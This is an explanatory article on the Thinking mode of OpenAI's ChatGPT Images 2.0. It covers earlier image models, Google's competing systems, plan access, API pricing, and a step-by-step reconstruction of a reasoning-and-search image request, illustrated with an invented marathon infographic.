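# Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0: reasoning, web search and sets of images from one prompt

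## Image generation before April 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It has an Instant mode, which draws immediately, and a Thinking mode, in which a language model works on the request first. The language model can plan the picture, search the web and make several images before answering. None of OpenAI's earlier image models had such a step, although Google had sold a model with one since November 2025.

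### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model generates a new image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train it on a large set of captioned images, from which it learns statistical links between words and how things look. Most recent systems use diffusion or autoregressive generation, and some combine the two.

Diffusion starts from noise. During training, a program takes a real image and mixes in random noise, a little more at each step, until nothing else remains. The network learns to estimate the noise that went in. As a formula, the image at step t is

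xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + bₜ · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the random noise, and the weight aₜ falls towards zero as bₜ rises. Generation runs the process backwards. The program begins with pure noise, the network estimates how much of it to take away, the program removes a portion, and the cycle repeats. The prompt steers the estimate at every step. Because the whole canvas changes together, broad shapes tend to appear early and fine detail late.

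Autoregressive generation borrows the method of language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each choice depending on everything before it. For pictures, an encoder first converts images into sequences of tokens that stand for small pieces of visual information, and the model learns to predict the next one. The probability of a whole picture is then a long product:

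p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. This method is attractive because one sequence can contain both words and pictures. A single model can therefore handle both, and it can directly use what it learned from text or from the earlier conversation when it generates an image.

In either case, generation ends with the last step or the last token. If the prompt asked for six chairs and the picture has five, the basic procedure does not include a check that would find the error.

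### Reasoning, tools and the web

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. If a user asks for a poster of the week's weather, the model might list the seven days, choose a layout, and identify that the temperatures are missing. It can also use more computation on a hard request than on an easy one.

To get the temperatures, the model needs to make a tool call. It writes a request to another program, such as a search engine or an image generator. The software around the model runs that program and returns the result, which the model uses to continue its response. A language model can "draw" this way by having an image generator produce the image.

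Image models need search for recent facts because their training data ends at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff. Google's developer guide to its Gemini 3 models lists a January 2025 cutoff for two image models that the company released in November 2025 and February 2026. Without search, such a model has no data for a chart of last month's election, so the numbers would be guesses. Web grounding means basing an image's content on web pages retrieved at the time of the request. It supplies newer facts, but the pages may be wrong, and the model may still reproduce their content incorrectly.

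### OpenAI's models from DALL·E 3 to GPT Image 1.5

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI documented in October 2023, was a diffusion model that received its prompts from a language model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the user talked to GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the image model, adding detail where the request was vague. GPT-4 also rewrote prompts from developers who used DALL·E 3 in their own programs, and they could not turn this off. In an example from OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*, a one-line request for an endless grid of cubes became a paragraph that specified an isometric perspective, consistent light and cubes stretching into the distance.

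GPT-4 did some limited planning by elaborating on the request before the drawing began, but the system card describes no search for facts. OpenAI reported that in early versions the elaboration sometimes introduced errors by adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that were not human.

Image classifiers checked the finished picture for forbidden content and could block it. When a classifier marked an image as racy, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag that made the diffusion process steer away from whatever had triggered the classifier. So OpenAI already had a loop of drawing, inspecting and redrawing in 2023, but it tested for nudity and sexual content, not for whether the picture matched the request.

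DALL·E 3 also could not reliably keep a character the same from one picture to the next. The image model received only text, and the developer interface (API) returned one image per request. Two pictures of the same red-haired detective shared only a written description, which left much of the face unspecified. Asking ChatGPT for a change did not solve this, because OpenAI's approach worked through more detailed prompts "instead of through editing the image directly".

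OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default image generator on 25 March 2025. The new generator, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), was built into GPT-4o, the company's model for text, images and sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document published the same day, states that DALL·E "operates as a diffusion model", whereas 4o image generation is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". However, the addendum also describes the chat model calling a "4o image generation tool", with filters applied to the prompt before the tool generates an image, so some separation between conversation and image generation remained.

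The launch post also hints at the design in a sample picture of a woman at a whiteboard. OpenAI's prompt for the picture dictates the text on the board, which supposes a single large autoregressive transformer (the type of network behind most language models) for text, pixels and sound, and lists the pros and cons. The pros include world knowledge and better lettering, and the cons include "compute not adaptive". The text is a supposition used to demonstrate handwriting, so it isn't a reliable specification of the model. But the drawback is real for a model that spends much the same effort on a plain apple as on a crowded diagram, and a reasoning step before the drawing is one way to address it.

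GPT-4o was a large practical advance. It could take photographs as input and alter them. OpenAI said it could handle up to 10 to 20 distinct objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. It often took up to a minute to generate an image. OpenAI opened the technology to developers in April as gpt-image-1. In *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, the software developer Simon Willison called the name terrible because it had no visible connection to GPT-4o.

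The gaps had narrowed but not closed. The generator took its facts from what OpenAI called the model's "inherent knowledge base and chat context". A user could paste the day's temperatures into the conversation and have them drawn, but OpenAI described no step in which the generator looked them up. The addendum describes a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to check finished images against its content policies and block violations. That model did not plan or proofread images.

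Consistency improved most. Earlier images stayed in the conversation, so a user designing a video game character could refine it over several rounds and keep its appearance coherent. The user still had to request each picture in turn and check it for unwanted changes. The post doesn't describe a way to generate a whole set of scenes from one prompt.

GPT Image 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) promoted its precise editing and its speed, up to four times that of its predecessor. A user could change one thing in a photograph and expect the lighting, composition and people's faces to stay the same, including through later edits. The model also followed more detailed instructions, which OpenAI demonstrated with a six-by-six grid containing a specified item in each cell. It worked with whichever chat model the user had selected, so in effect there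 was no slower setting that gave it more time to think.

 That phrase is a paraphrase; OpenAI's own words were "you don't need to select anything in order to use it".

The post mentions neither web search nor a reasoning step, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that "results remain imperfect". The Thai edition, *ChatGPT Images โฉมใหม่มาแล้ว*, includes a poster OpenAI had requested of deep-sea creatures at their proper depths. In the caption, OpenAI acknowledges some scientific errors and puts overall accuracy at about 70%. The company did not explain how it arrived at the figure, and one poster is weak evidence. A search could settle questions such as the depth at which an anglerfish lives, but GPT Image 1.5 had to rely on its training. The model preserved characters well from edit to edit, but the post again describes changes to one picture at a time.

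### Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2

By then OpenAI was trying to catch up with Google. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, judged that Google's Nano Banana had overtaken OpenAI's March feature and that Nano Banana Pro had widened the gap. Nano Banana is Google's nickname for the image models in its Gemini family. The first came out in August 2025 and was meant for quick, casual editing. TechTalks' *Google’s Nano Banana Pro might be the ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2025) covered the Pro model on 20 November. That model had a reasoning step and access to search.

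Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana 🍌)*, the developer documentation from that month, describes a "Thinking" process that the model used by default and developers could not disable. The model produced up to two interim images to test composition and logic, and the last image in the process was also the final output. Developers could inspect these drafts and the accompanying text. This is closer to a model checking its own work than anything in OpenAI's documents of the time, although Google gave no figures for how often a draft exposed a mistake that the final image avoided.

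Developers could switch on Google Search as a tool. The documentation includes a sample request for a five-day weather chart of San Francisco with suggestions for what to wear. The model retrieved the forecast through Google Search, drew the chart, and returned it with the top three web sources. The image model did not receive pictures found in the search, so it could use a written description of a rare bird but not a photograph of one.

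Consumers used these features in the Gemini app by selecting "Create images" and the "Thinking" model, according to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*. Free users got a limited quota before the app switched them back to the original Nano Banana. Google also said the model could combine up to 14 input images and preserve the likeness of up to five people. For developers, *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, by Fortin and Raisinghani, presented a demonstration app that made multi-page comic books starring the user and a friend. The documentation includes a single sample response containing three separate pictures, one for each stage of baking macarons.

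Google released Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026 and pitched it as offering Pro's abilities at higher speed. Its main addition was the ability to use pictures from the web as visual references, which removed the restriction on Pro. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, gives a prompt for a Cubist view of the Clos Lucé museum that tells the model to search for visual references before generating the image. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a later edition of the documentation, states that image search cannot look for people.

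Reasoning became adjustable with Nano Banana 2. Fortin and Alessio (2026), in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, describe a minimal level, which was the default, and a high level for complicated prompts. Google's pages are inconsistent about whether developers could turn reasoning off altogether. The documentation says they could not, but the model page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, lists image search as working "with Thinking on or off". *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* notes that Google disclosed little about how the model worked beyond its basis in Gemini 3 Flash.

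Nano Banana 2 could also produce a series of images. One of Raisinghani's sample prompts is for a story about three fluffy friends who build a tree house, told in six separate images with the same characters and clothes throughout. Raisinghani put the limit at five characters and 14 objects in a single workflow, but the later documentation lists four characters and ten objects for the same model. Both sets of limits come from the developer, and a showcase example doesn't show how often details such as the colour of the clothes changed between images.

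Reasoning before drawing, web grounding and multi-picture stories therefore all existed before Images 2.0. On launch day, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* described thinking before generating as a core capability that Images 2.0 shared with Nano Banana Pro. Images 2.0 was OpenAI's first image model with thinking, and it came five months after Google's.

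## The April 2026 launch and the two modes

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 with the post *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). A company representative quoted in *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0* said the model was "available across ChatGPT, Codex, and the API". Codex is OpenAI's coding assistant, where users can make pictures for the software they are building. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) reported that the model was also coming to Canva AI 2.0, a design product from another company.

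Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) described the release as part of an effort to win over professionals, with complex charts and scientific diagrams as the main attraction. *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the leap from gpt-image-1 to gpt-image-2 to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-5 on the launch livestream. The comparison skips GPT Image 1.5, which had been available in ChatGPT since December, so it overstates the step for ChatGPT users.

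OpenAI in effect launched two things that day. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) first introduce the image model, for every plan, and then "images with thinking", their name for Thinking mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) calls the mode without reasoning both "instant" and "standard".

### What the modes share

Both modes use GPT Image 2, so free users also get the new image model. Much of the improvement over GPT Image 1.5 therefore does not depend on Thinking.

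OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2*, a launch-day post for developers, gives a maximum resolution of 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels along the longer side. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* lists aspect ratios from 3:1, a wide banner, to 1:3, a tall strip.

Lettering also improved, especially in non-Latin scripts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a commercial blog post, attributes this to the base model rather than the reasoning. If so, someone who wants a menu in Japanese doesn't need a subscription, as long as they supply the dishes and prices.

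The modes also have the same knowledge cutoff, December 2025. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launched With Native Thinking, Multiple Output Capabilities, & More* gives the example of a recipe infographic, where the model can fill in ingredients the user left out. Instant users have to supply any information from after the cutoff, such as the medal table of the February 2026 Winter Olympics.

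### What Thinking adds

The system card attributes web search and multi-image generation to Thinking mode, and eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* also lists them as paid features. The Decoder gives the maximum as eight images. OpenAI's post for developers also says the model can "self-check" when it works with a reasoning model.

Users get Thinking mode by selecting a Thinking or Pro model in ChatGPT before asking for an image. On 28 April, a week after the launch, OpenAI moved the model picker into the prompt box for Plus, Pro and Business users on the web and put the thinking effort setting in the same menu. The release note is about ChatGPT in general and has no explanation of how more effort affects an image.

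| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | All, including Free | Plus, Pro and Business |
| How to select it | Ask for an image without choosing a reasoning model | Choose a Thinking or Pro model, then ask |
| Web search | No | Yes, during the request |
| Images per prompt | One, according to Digital Applied | Up to eight |
| Uploaded files | Images, for editing | Images, plus documents according to Digital Applied |
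| Checks its picture against the request | OpenAI describes no such step | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Waiting time | Up to a few minutes; no separate figure | Up to a few minutes; no separate figure |
| Usage limit | No number in OpenAI's help page | No number in OpenAI's help page |

The entries on the one-image limit in Instant mode and the use of uploaded documents in Thinking mode are less well sourced than the rest. Both come from Digital Applied, which sells services and did not build the product. The one-image limit does fit OpenAI's description of multiple images as a feature Thinking added.

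OpenAI gives only vague waiting times. Its help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, says that an image "may take a few minutes", depending on the complexity of the request, and that users can keep using ChatGPT meanwhile. That wording dates from October 2026, when the page already described the next version. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Image generation*, gives a time of up to two minutes for a complex prompt. Neither source gives separate times for the two modes. Thinking should normally be slower, since reasoning and searching take time before drawing starts, and eight images take more work than one. The image model's settings also affect speed. Joe (2026), in *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*, tested the three quality settings through the API on launch day, without Thinking mode, and found the highest much slower than the lowest.

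OpenAI's help page gives no daily image limit for any plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) state on 8 September that "existing image-generation limits are unchanged", which confirms that limits existed but doesn't specify them. A Thinking user may also reach a separate limit on the reasoning model. Since March, paid users who used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance had dropped to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's notes don't explain what happens to an image request at that point, and a heavy user might notice a change in the planning before reaching any limit on images.

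### Which subscribers had access

Launch reports disagreed about who could use Thinking. eWeek, heise online and the Free Press Journal listed Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, and the Free Press Journal expected Enterprise customers to follow shortly. FeedBagel's aggregated summary, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with Web Search Capabilities*, said Enterprise customers already had access.

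OpenAI's announcements were not quite consistent about which plans included images with thinking. Its launch post on X, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is available starting today*, listed Plus, Pro and Business, with "Enterprise soon". The release notes of the same day listed "all paid ChatGPT plans", which can't be literally true if Enterprise customers were still waiting. That wording would also include Go, a paid plan below Plus that OpenAI's other lists leave out.

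The help page confirms the shorter list. On 27 October 2026, six months after the launch, it still listed Plus, Pro and Business as the plans with access, with Enterprise and Edu (the plan for universities) to follow "soon". On that evidence, OpenAI made no lasting change to access before September, and FeedBagel's version was wrong, or at least premature.

From 18 March, users on the Free and Go plans could select "Thinking" from a menu, which gave them GPT-5.4 mini, and on 14 August OpenAI announced a "Think" option for them on the web. Both options have ChatGPT reason through hard questions. Neither announcement mentions images, and the October help page doesn't list either plan under images with thinking. A free user could therefore select "Thinking" and ask for a picture without being entitled to the web search and image sets that OpenAI had advertised.

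Plus, at $20 a month, was the cheapest of the three eligible plans for an individual. Pro cost $100 or $200, depending on how much Codex use the subscriber wanted. Digital Applied reports that Pro users also got an "ImageGen Pro" layer, but adds that OpenAI had not fully explained how it differed from ordinary Thinking. The release notes mention only that the feature works with Pro models.

### What developers got

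The model was available through the API on launch day. OpenAI told developers they could use gpt-image-2 "starting today", although Bloomberg's report mentions only ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* lists the model's dated version as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. Willison had it running that same day. OpenAI's Python library did not yet list the new model, but it didn't check model names, so entering "gpt-image-2" was enough.

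That call gave a developer only the image model, which takes in text and images and returns images. OpenAI's technical page for GPT Image 2 lists function calling, a form of tool call, as "not supported". The model cannot start a web search by itself.

Reasoning and search have to come from a language model that calls the image model. Another edition of OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes two routes. With the Image API, the developer sends a prompt straight to the image model. With the Responses API, the developer picks a general language model, which calls the image generator as one of its tools and can continue over several turns of conversation. A developer who wants something like Thinking mode would take the second route, pick a reasoning model and give it a search tool as well.

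It is uncertain whether that reproduces Thinking mode exactly. A developer asked about this under OpenAI's launch post. Another participant thought it was probably what OpenAI meant, but suspected that search inside ChatGPT could return pictures for the model to look at, while search in the API could not. This was an outsider's guess, though a reasonable one, and the difference would matter for a request such as drawing a particular building. OpenAI said in the post only that gpt-image-2 could research, transform inputs, produce variations and check itself "with reasoning models".

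OpenAI's guide lists no thinking parameter for gpt-image-2, although Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* refers to one in the API. The guide does list sizes and a quality setting of low, medium, high or automatic, which controls how finely the model renders the picture. The Image API also has a parameter, n, for requesting several images at once. Unlike the eight-image feature in ChatGPT, it doesn't use a language model to work out first what each picture should contain.

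Developers could also generate images larger than the 2K in the announcement. The guide lists a maximum size of 3840 by 2160 pixels (4K). Both sides must be multiples of 16 pixels, and the total must be between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels. According to OpenAI's technical page, free API accounts have no access, and paying accounts are limited to between 20 and 250 images a minute, depending on their tier. One developer complained under the launch post that Google allowed 5,000 requests a minute for Nano Banana 2.

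According to a developer in the same discussion, people using Codex with a ChatGPT subscription could reach the image generator only through a language model, and the direct image endpoints rejected the subscription's credentials.

### The cost of one image and of eight

OpenAI bills API users by the token. At launch, gpt-image-2 cost $5 per million tokens of text input (mainly the prompt), $8 per million tokens of image input and $30 per million tokens of image output. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* confirms that the company kept these rates for the successor.

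These prices mean little without the number of tokens in a picture, and OpenAI provided a calculator for that instead of a formula. A developer worked the formula out and posted it in *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator*. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, it is

tokens = q · r · (2,000,000 + w · h) / 4,000,000, rounded up

where q is 16 for low quality, 48 for medium and 96 for high. The value r is q multiplied by the short side and divided by the long side, rounded to a whole number. For a square, r equals q. A high-quality square of 1024 by 1024 pixels therefore comes to 96 · 96 · 3,048,576 / 4,000,000, or 7,024 tokens after rounding. At $30 per million, that is about 21 cents.

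The formula is unofficial, but it matches the two counts from OpenAI's calculator that a developer noted in *Livestream starting now*, 7,024 tokens for the square image and 5,488 for a 1536 by 1024 landscape image. It also gives exactly the 13,342 tokens that Willison used for one 4K image. For low and medium quality, it agrees with the prices of $0.006 and $0.053 that Joe took from OpenAI.

| Size and quality | Output tokens per image | One image | Eight images |
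|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1024 × 1024, low | 196 | $0.006 | $0.05 |
| 1024 × 1024, medium | 1,756 | $0.053 | $0.42 |
| 1024 × 1024, high | 7,024 | $0.211 | $1.69 |
| 1536 × 1024, high | 5,488 | $0.165 | $1.32 |
| 3840 × 2160, high | 13,342 | $0.400 | $3.20 |

The landscape image has 50% more pixels than the small square but costs less. The developer who first noticed this wondered whether it was a billing error. The price can fall because r shrinks as the picture gets wider, which can outweigh the added area. OpenAI says in its guide that a larger non-square image sometimes uses fewer tokens. By the same formula, a high-quality 2K square (2048 by 2048 pixels) costs about 43 cents, slightly more than a 4K landscape with almost twice the pixels. A developer making a set of eight images could save a fair amount by choosing their shape carefully.

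GPT Image 2 cost less per token than the previous model but often more per image. OpenAI's *chatgpt-image-latest* lists the previous ChatGPT image model at $32 per million output tokens. A high-quality square image from the earlier models used 4,160 tokens, according to the guide, or about 13 cents at that rate. The same kind of image cost nearly 60% more with GPT Image 2, while a low-quality one cost less, at $0.006 instead of $0.009.

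The figures for eight images are a minimum for anyone trying to copy Thinking mode through the API, because they cover only the image model's output. With the Responses API, OpenAI also charges for the language model's tokens, at a cost that depends on which model the developer picks and how long it works on the request. Reference pictures add image input at $8 per million tokens, and gpt-image-2 always processes them at high fidelity, which increases the number of tokens. Any rejected drafts would also add to the bill.

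ChatGPT subscribers don't pay per image. The $20 monthly price of Plus would buy about 95 high-quality square images through the API, or nearly 12 sets of eight, before any charge for reasoning.

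## How a Thinking request becomes a picture

OpenAI has described what Thinking mode can do, but it has not published the order of the steps, the instructions its models receive, or a record of a complete request. Its scattered statements, its developer documentation and the launch coverage still allow a fairly detailed reconstruction.

| Step | Stated by OpenAI or in launch coverage | Visible to the ChatGPT user | Inferred |
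|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt and files | Thinking can analyse uploaded material | Their own message and attachment | The reasoning model reads both first |
| Decide what is missing | The model uses the web "as needed" | Sometimes a follow-up question | The model compares the request with what it knows |
| Search the web | Live search data can go into the image | No list of pages in OpenAI's help page | The model can search more than once |
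| Plan content and layout | The model reasons about structure before drawing | No view of the plan in the help page | A rewritten prompt carries the plan |
| Call the image model | GPT Image 2 draws, with safety checks before and after | A wait of up to a few minutes | The call works as it does in the API |
| Check the result | Thinking can verify its outputs | No rejected drafts in the help page | The reasoning model looks at the picture |
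| Redraw or answer | No published rule | The finished picture | The model can edit the draft or start again |

Suppose a Plus subscriber wants an infographic about the Port Ellery Marathon, an invented race held on 8 March 2026. In late April, the subscriber selects a Thinking model, attaches the organiser's 2025 poster as a style guide, and asks for the numbers of starters and finishers, a comparison with last year, and a picture of the new medal. The organiser's results page lists 14,000 registered runners, 12,500 starters and 11,250 finishers. The 2025 race had 10,000 starters and 9,200 finishers, and both figures are on the poster.

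### Reading the prompt and the file

The user picks a Thinking or Pro model before asking, so a reasoning model presumably reads the request first. Thinking mode also accepts documents, according to Digital Applied, and two other reports support this claim. The Verge, quoted in the news digest uptospeed (2026), reported that ChatGPT could make visual explainers from uploaded files when the user had selected a thinking model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text* (2026) also lists analysis of uploaded materials as a thinking feature.

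VentureBeat saw a demonstration at a closed press briefing. Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT Images, uploaded a complex PowerPoint file about internal product strategies. The system condensed the main data, picked out the correct logos and made a professional-looking poster that kept the file's style.

GPT Image 2 accepts only text and images, so another program had to open the PowerPoint file. The reasoning model most likely extracted the text and passed it on in a prompt, with the logos as reference pictures, because a written description is rarely precise enough to reproduce a logo. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The demonstration is good evidence that the feature exists but weak evidence that it is reliable, because OpenAI chose the file and VentureBeat doesn't say whether the poster's figures match those in the slides. The task also didn't require a web search, since the facts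 were already in the file.

In the marathon example, the attached poster is useful but a little risky. It provides the colours and typefaces the user wants, and the figures needed for the comparison. But if the model mistakes the poster's 9,200 finishers for this year's number before it starts searching, the infographic will be wrong.

### Deciding what is missing

heise online reported that the model brings in information from the web and its existing knowledge "as needed". If so, selecting Thinking doesn't guarantee a search. The model has to decide whether it needs one, and OpenAI has not explained how it does that.

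For Port Ellery, the model has the 2025 figures and the length of a marathon, 42.195 kilometres. This year's race took place after the knowledge cutoff, so the model doesn't have the results or a picture of the new medal. Instant mode doesn't have them either, and has no way to get them.

An Instant user might therefore get an attractive infographic with correct figures for 2025 and invented ones for 2026. The infographic could also repeat the 2025 figures under a 2026 heading, or ChatGPT might ask for the data. If the user pastes in the organiser's results, Instant mode can draw them without searching. Thinking mode would then still offer planning and a check, but the user would have done the research.

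You often can't tell from a finished picture whether the model searched the web. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) gave GPT Image 2 the prompt "Research LIME Drug Design and make a detailed infographic about it." The model produced a polished infographic with several panels, which the paper presents as evidence of world knowledge, among other abilities. The information in it could have come from training data, web pages or both. The same is true of a map that VentureBeat's reporter made of the Aztec, Maya and Inca empires, since an image model could have learned about all three in training.

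### Searching the web

The Decoder describes the search as part of the reasoning process, so the model can probably read one page, find that something is missing and search again. For the marathon, it might start with the results page, then look for an announcement of the medal, and then for a photograph. It is unclear whether ChatGPT passes photographs from a search to GPT Image 2. If it passes on only text, the medal in the picture will be a guess based on a description.

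The model could easily open the wrong page. An annual race leaves many similar pages online, and last year's results may rank above this year's. A report from race day may also give a provisional count. Even on the correct page, the model could mistake the number of registered runners, 14,000, for the number of starters. The infographic would then show growth of 40% since 2025 instead of the correct 25%.

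Researchers have measured errors of this kind in other systems. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, used news from July 2026 to write 500 prompts about things that had only just appeared. They deliberately chose subjects that are easy to confuse with something else, such as a football club's new kit, for which a search also returns last season's. For each subject, they collected eight image results and calculated

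confusion = 1 − (results that show the right thing ÷ all results)

They kept only subjects with a value of at least 0.5. If six of the eight results for the Port Ellery medal showed medals from earlier years, the value would be 0.75.

The best existing system they tested used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model much newer than those available in April. It found a correct reference picture for 51.5% of the prompts. Their own system, Ranger-8B, found one for 67.2%. Ranger first searches text to find what distinguishes the new thing from older ones. It then compares the candidate pictures with those facts and with each other, and crops the chosen picture if it contains distracting objects.

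Reading first improved the image search. Ranger's first search had a correct picture among the top four results 71.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% when GPT-5.1 wrote the query straight from the prompt. Better references also improved the pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 out of 100 with its own search and 58.9 with Ranger's references. GPT Image 2 with search scored 26.4. These prompts are much harder than most everyday requests, so an ordinary user should see fewer failures.

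Some systems also lack a way to reject every search result. *World-To-Image* (2025) instructs an agent to rate candidate pictures on their match with the query, quality, usefulness and distinctiveness, and says it "must select at least one image". If every candidate shows last year's medal, the agent still has to pick one. OpenAI has not published the equivalent instructions for ChatGPT.

### Planning the content and layout

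Once it has the facts, the model decides what to include and where to put it. According to The Verge, the generator "reason[s] through the structure of the image before generating", a phrase the report quotes, probably from OpenAI. For Port Ellery, the model might put the number of finishers, 11,250, at the top, two bars below it showing the starters in each year, and the medal in a corner.

Planning can also introduce errors. The number of finishers rose by 2,050, but the share of starters who finished fell from 92% to 90%. A caption saying that runners did better this year would misrepresent correct data. Calling the field a record would require figures from every earlier year, which are not on the poster or the results page.

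In the API, the plan then reaches the image model as a rewritten prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the language model automatically revises the user's prompt when it uses the image generation tool, and developers can read the new version in the `revised_prompt` field. ChatGPT probably does something similar. The revised marathon prompt might specify every number and label, the position of the bars and the colours from the poster. GPT-4 was already expanding prompts for DALL·E 3 in 2023, so Thinking mode mainly adds the research and the time spent reasoning.

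ChatGPT users don't seem to have an equivalent of that field. A version of OpenAI's help page that covers the successor model describes how to share an image's prompt as a template, but it doesn't specify whether the template contains the user's own words or the revised prompt.

Instant mode can also handle a complicated layout if the user describes it explicitly. The Decoder tried both modes with a prompt for a photograph of a horse riding an astronaut, with a monkey on a tiger in the foreground. It judged both modes strong on detail but thought the Thinking picture looked more like a real photograph. It compared only one picture from each mode, so the difference could easily be chance.

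### Drawing the picture

According to OpenAI's system card, safety classifiers screen the request before it reaches the image model. A separate safety model, which also reasons, then checks all the text and images going into the image generation tool, and later the finished picture. Photographs from a web search presumably go through the same input check. These checks look for violations of OpenAI's content policies, so they would not stop an infographic with the wrong number of finishers.

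OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT Image 2 generates a picture. Research lead Boyuan Chen said at the press briefing that OpenAI had "revamped from scratch" the underlying architecture. Chen called the model a "generalist model" and a "GPT for images". At the briefing, Chen declined to confirm whether it used diffusion or autoregressive generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also would not say whether it was a hybrid of the two.

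"GPT for images" could be a hint at autoregressive generation, the method OpenAI named for its 2025 image generator. The API's charges for image output tokens are also weak evidence of this, since a company can bill by the token whatever method it uses. The method makes little difference to the earlier steps, because a reasoning model can search, plan and write a prompt whether or not the image model is autoregressive.

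It is also uncertain how closely the reasoning and the drawing are connected. VentureBeat and The Next Web both attribute the reasoning to OpenAI's "O-series", its first line of reasoning models, and The Next Web describes it as a change to the image model's architecture. In the API, a separate language model does the reasoning, which suggests a looser connection. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT works the same way, with the Thinking or Pro model from the menu controlling the process.

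Correct information can still be reproduced incorrectly at this stage. The prompt may specify 12,500 starters, and the picture may show 12,050. The labels could also be correct while the bar for 2026 is wrongly shorter than the one for 2025. That mistake is harder to spot, because the numbers all match the results page.

### Checking the picture and drawing it again

OpenAI told developers that the model could check itself, and both The Next Web and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* (2026) list checking outputs among its new abilities. None of them explains what the model compares, how often it can redraw, or what happens if it can't fix a fault. Presumably, the reasoning model looks at the draft as it would an uploaded image and compares it with the request.

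To correct a fault through the API, the language model can generate a new image or edit one already in the conversation. By default, the model chooses which to do. An edit could replace 12,050 with 12,500 and leave most of the picture alone, whereas a new image might correct the number but spoil the medal.

The research system *ToolArtist* (2026) shows how a developer can set up such a loop. Its agent is told to search for information and reference pictures, write a prompt, draw, and then review the result carefully. If it judges the result inadequate, it adjusts the prompt or changes the references and draws again. The loop depends on the agent's own judgement, so a fault the agent can't detect may remain after every round.

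Repeated checks can make a picture worse. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) measured the effect on 200 tasks, with scores out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana 2, gained 7.0 points from one round of checking its own picture and 9.4 points from two. The open-source model BAGEL gained 3.7 points from one round, but after two rounds it scored 3.2 points lower than with no check. Thinking in words before drawing raised Gemini's score by 7.4 points and BAGEL's by 6.1, but did not significantly improve a system built on Qwen-Image-Edit. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for Thinking mode, and these results vary too much to be a good guide to how it would score.

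In the marathon example, rereading the labels should catch 12,050, but it might not catch the short bar unless the model also compares the heights. If the model took its figures from the 2025 results page, comparing the picture with the plan wouldn't help, because both would contain the same mistake. The model would have to go back to the web and check the date on the page.

ChatGPT shows a picture in the conversation once the model accepts it. The help page doesn't mention a way to see rejected drafts, though Google offered one to developers using Nano Banana Pro.

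### Whether the sources stay with the picture

Someone who sees the infographic might want to know the source for the figure of 11,250 finishers. OpenAI's help page explains how to copy, save and share an image, but it doesn't mention a list of the web pages used to make it. ChatGPT may give sources in the text of its reply, but OpenAI doesn't promise this on the page. By contrast, Google's sample weather chart from Nano Banana Pro came with its web sources.

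Developers may not be able to see everything either. A commenter on OpenAI's launch post for developers complained that customers pay for the text the API's search tool loads into the model but cannot audit it. OpenAI may provide more information about searches than this single comment implies.

The Copy button puts the image on the clipboard, Save downloads it, and Share sends it to another app. Any source links in ChatGPT's reply are not part of the image, so the user must copy them separately to keep them with it.

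OpenAI does attach information about the image's own origin. The system card describes metadata in C2PA, an industry standard format for recording a file's origin, and an invisible watermark that helps OpenAI assess whether its products made an image. It doesn't describe either as recording the web pages behind the content. Someone could use them to establish that ChatGPT made the marathon infographic, but not to check whether the number of finishers was right. Metadata is also easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot.

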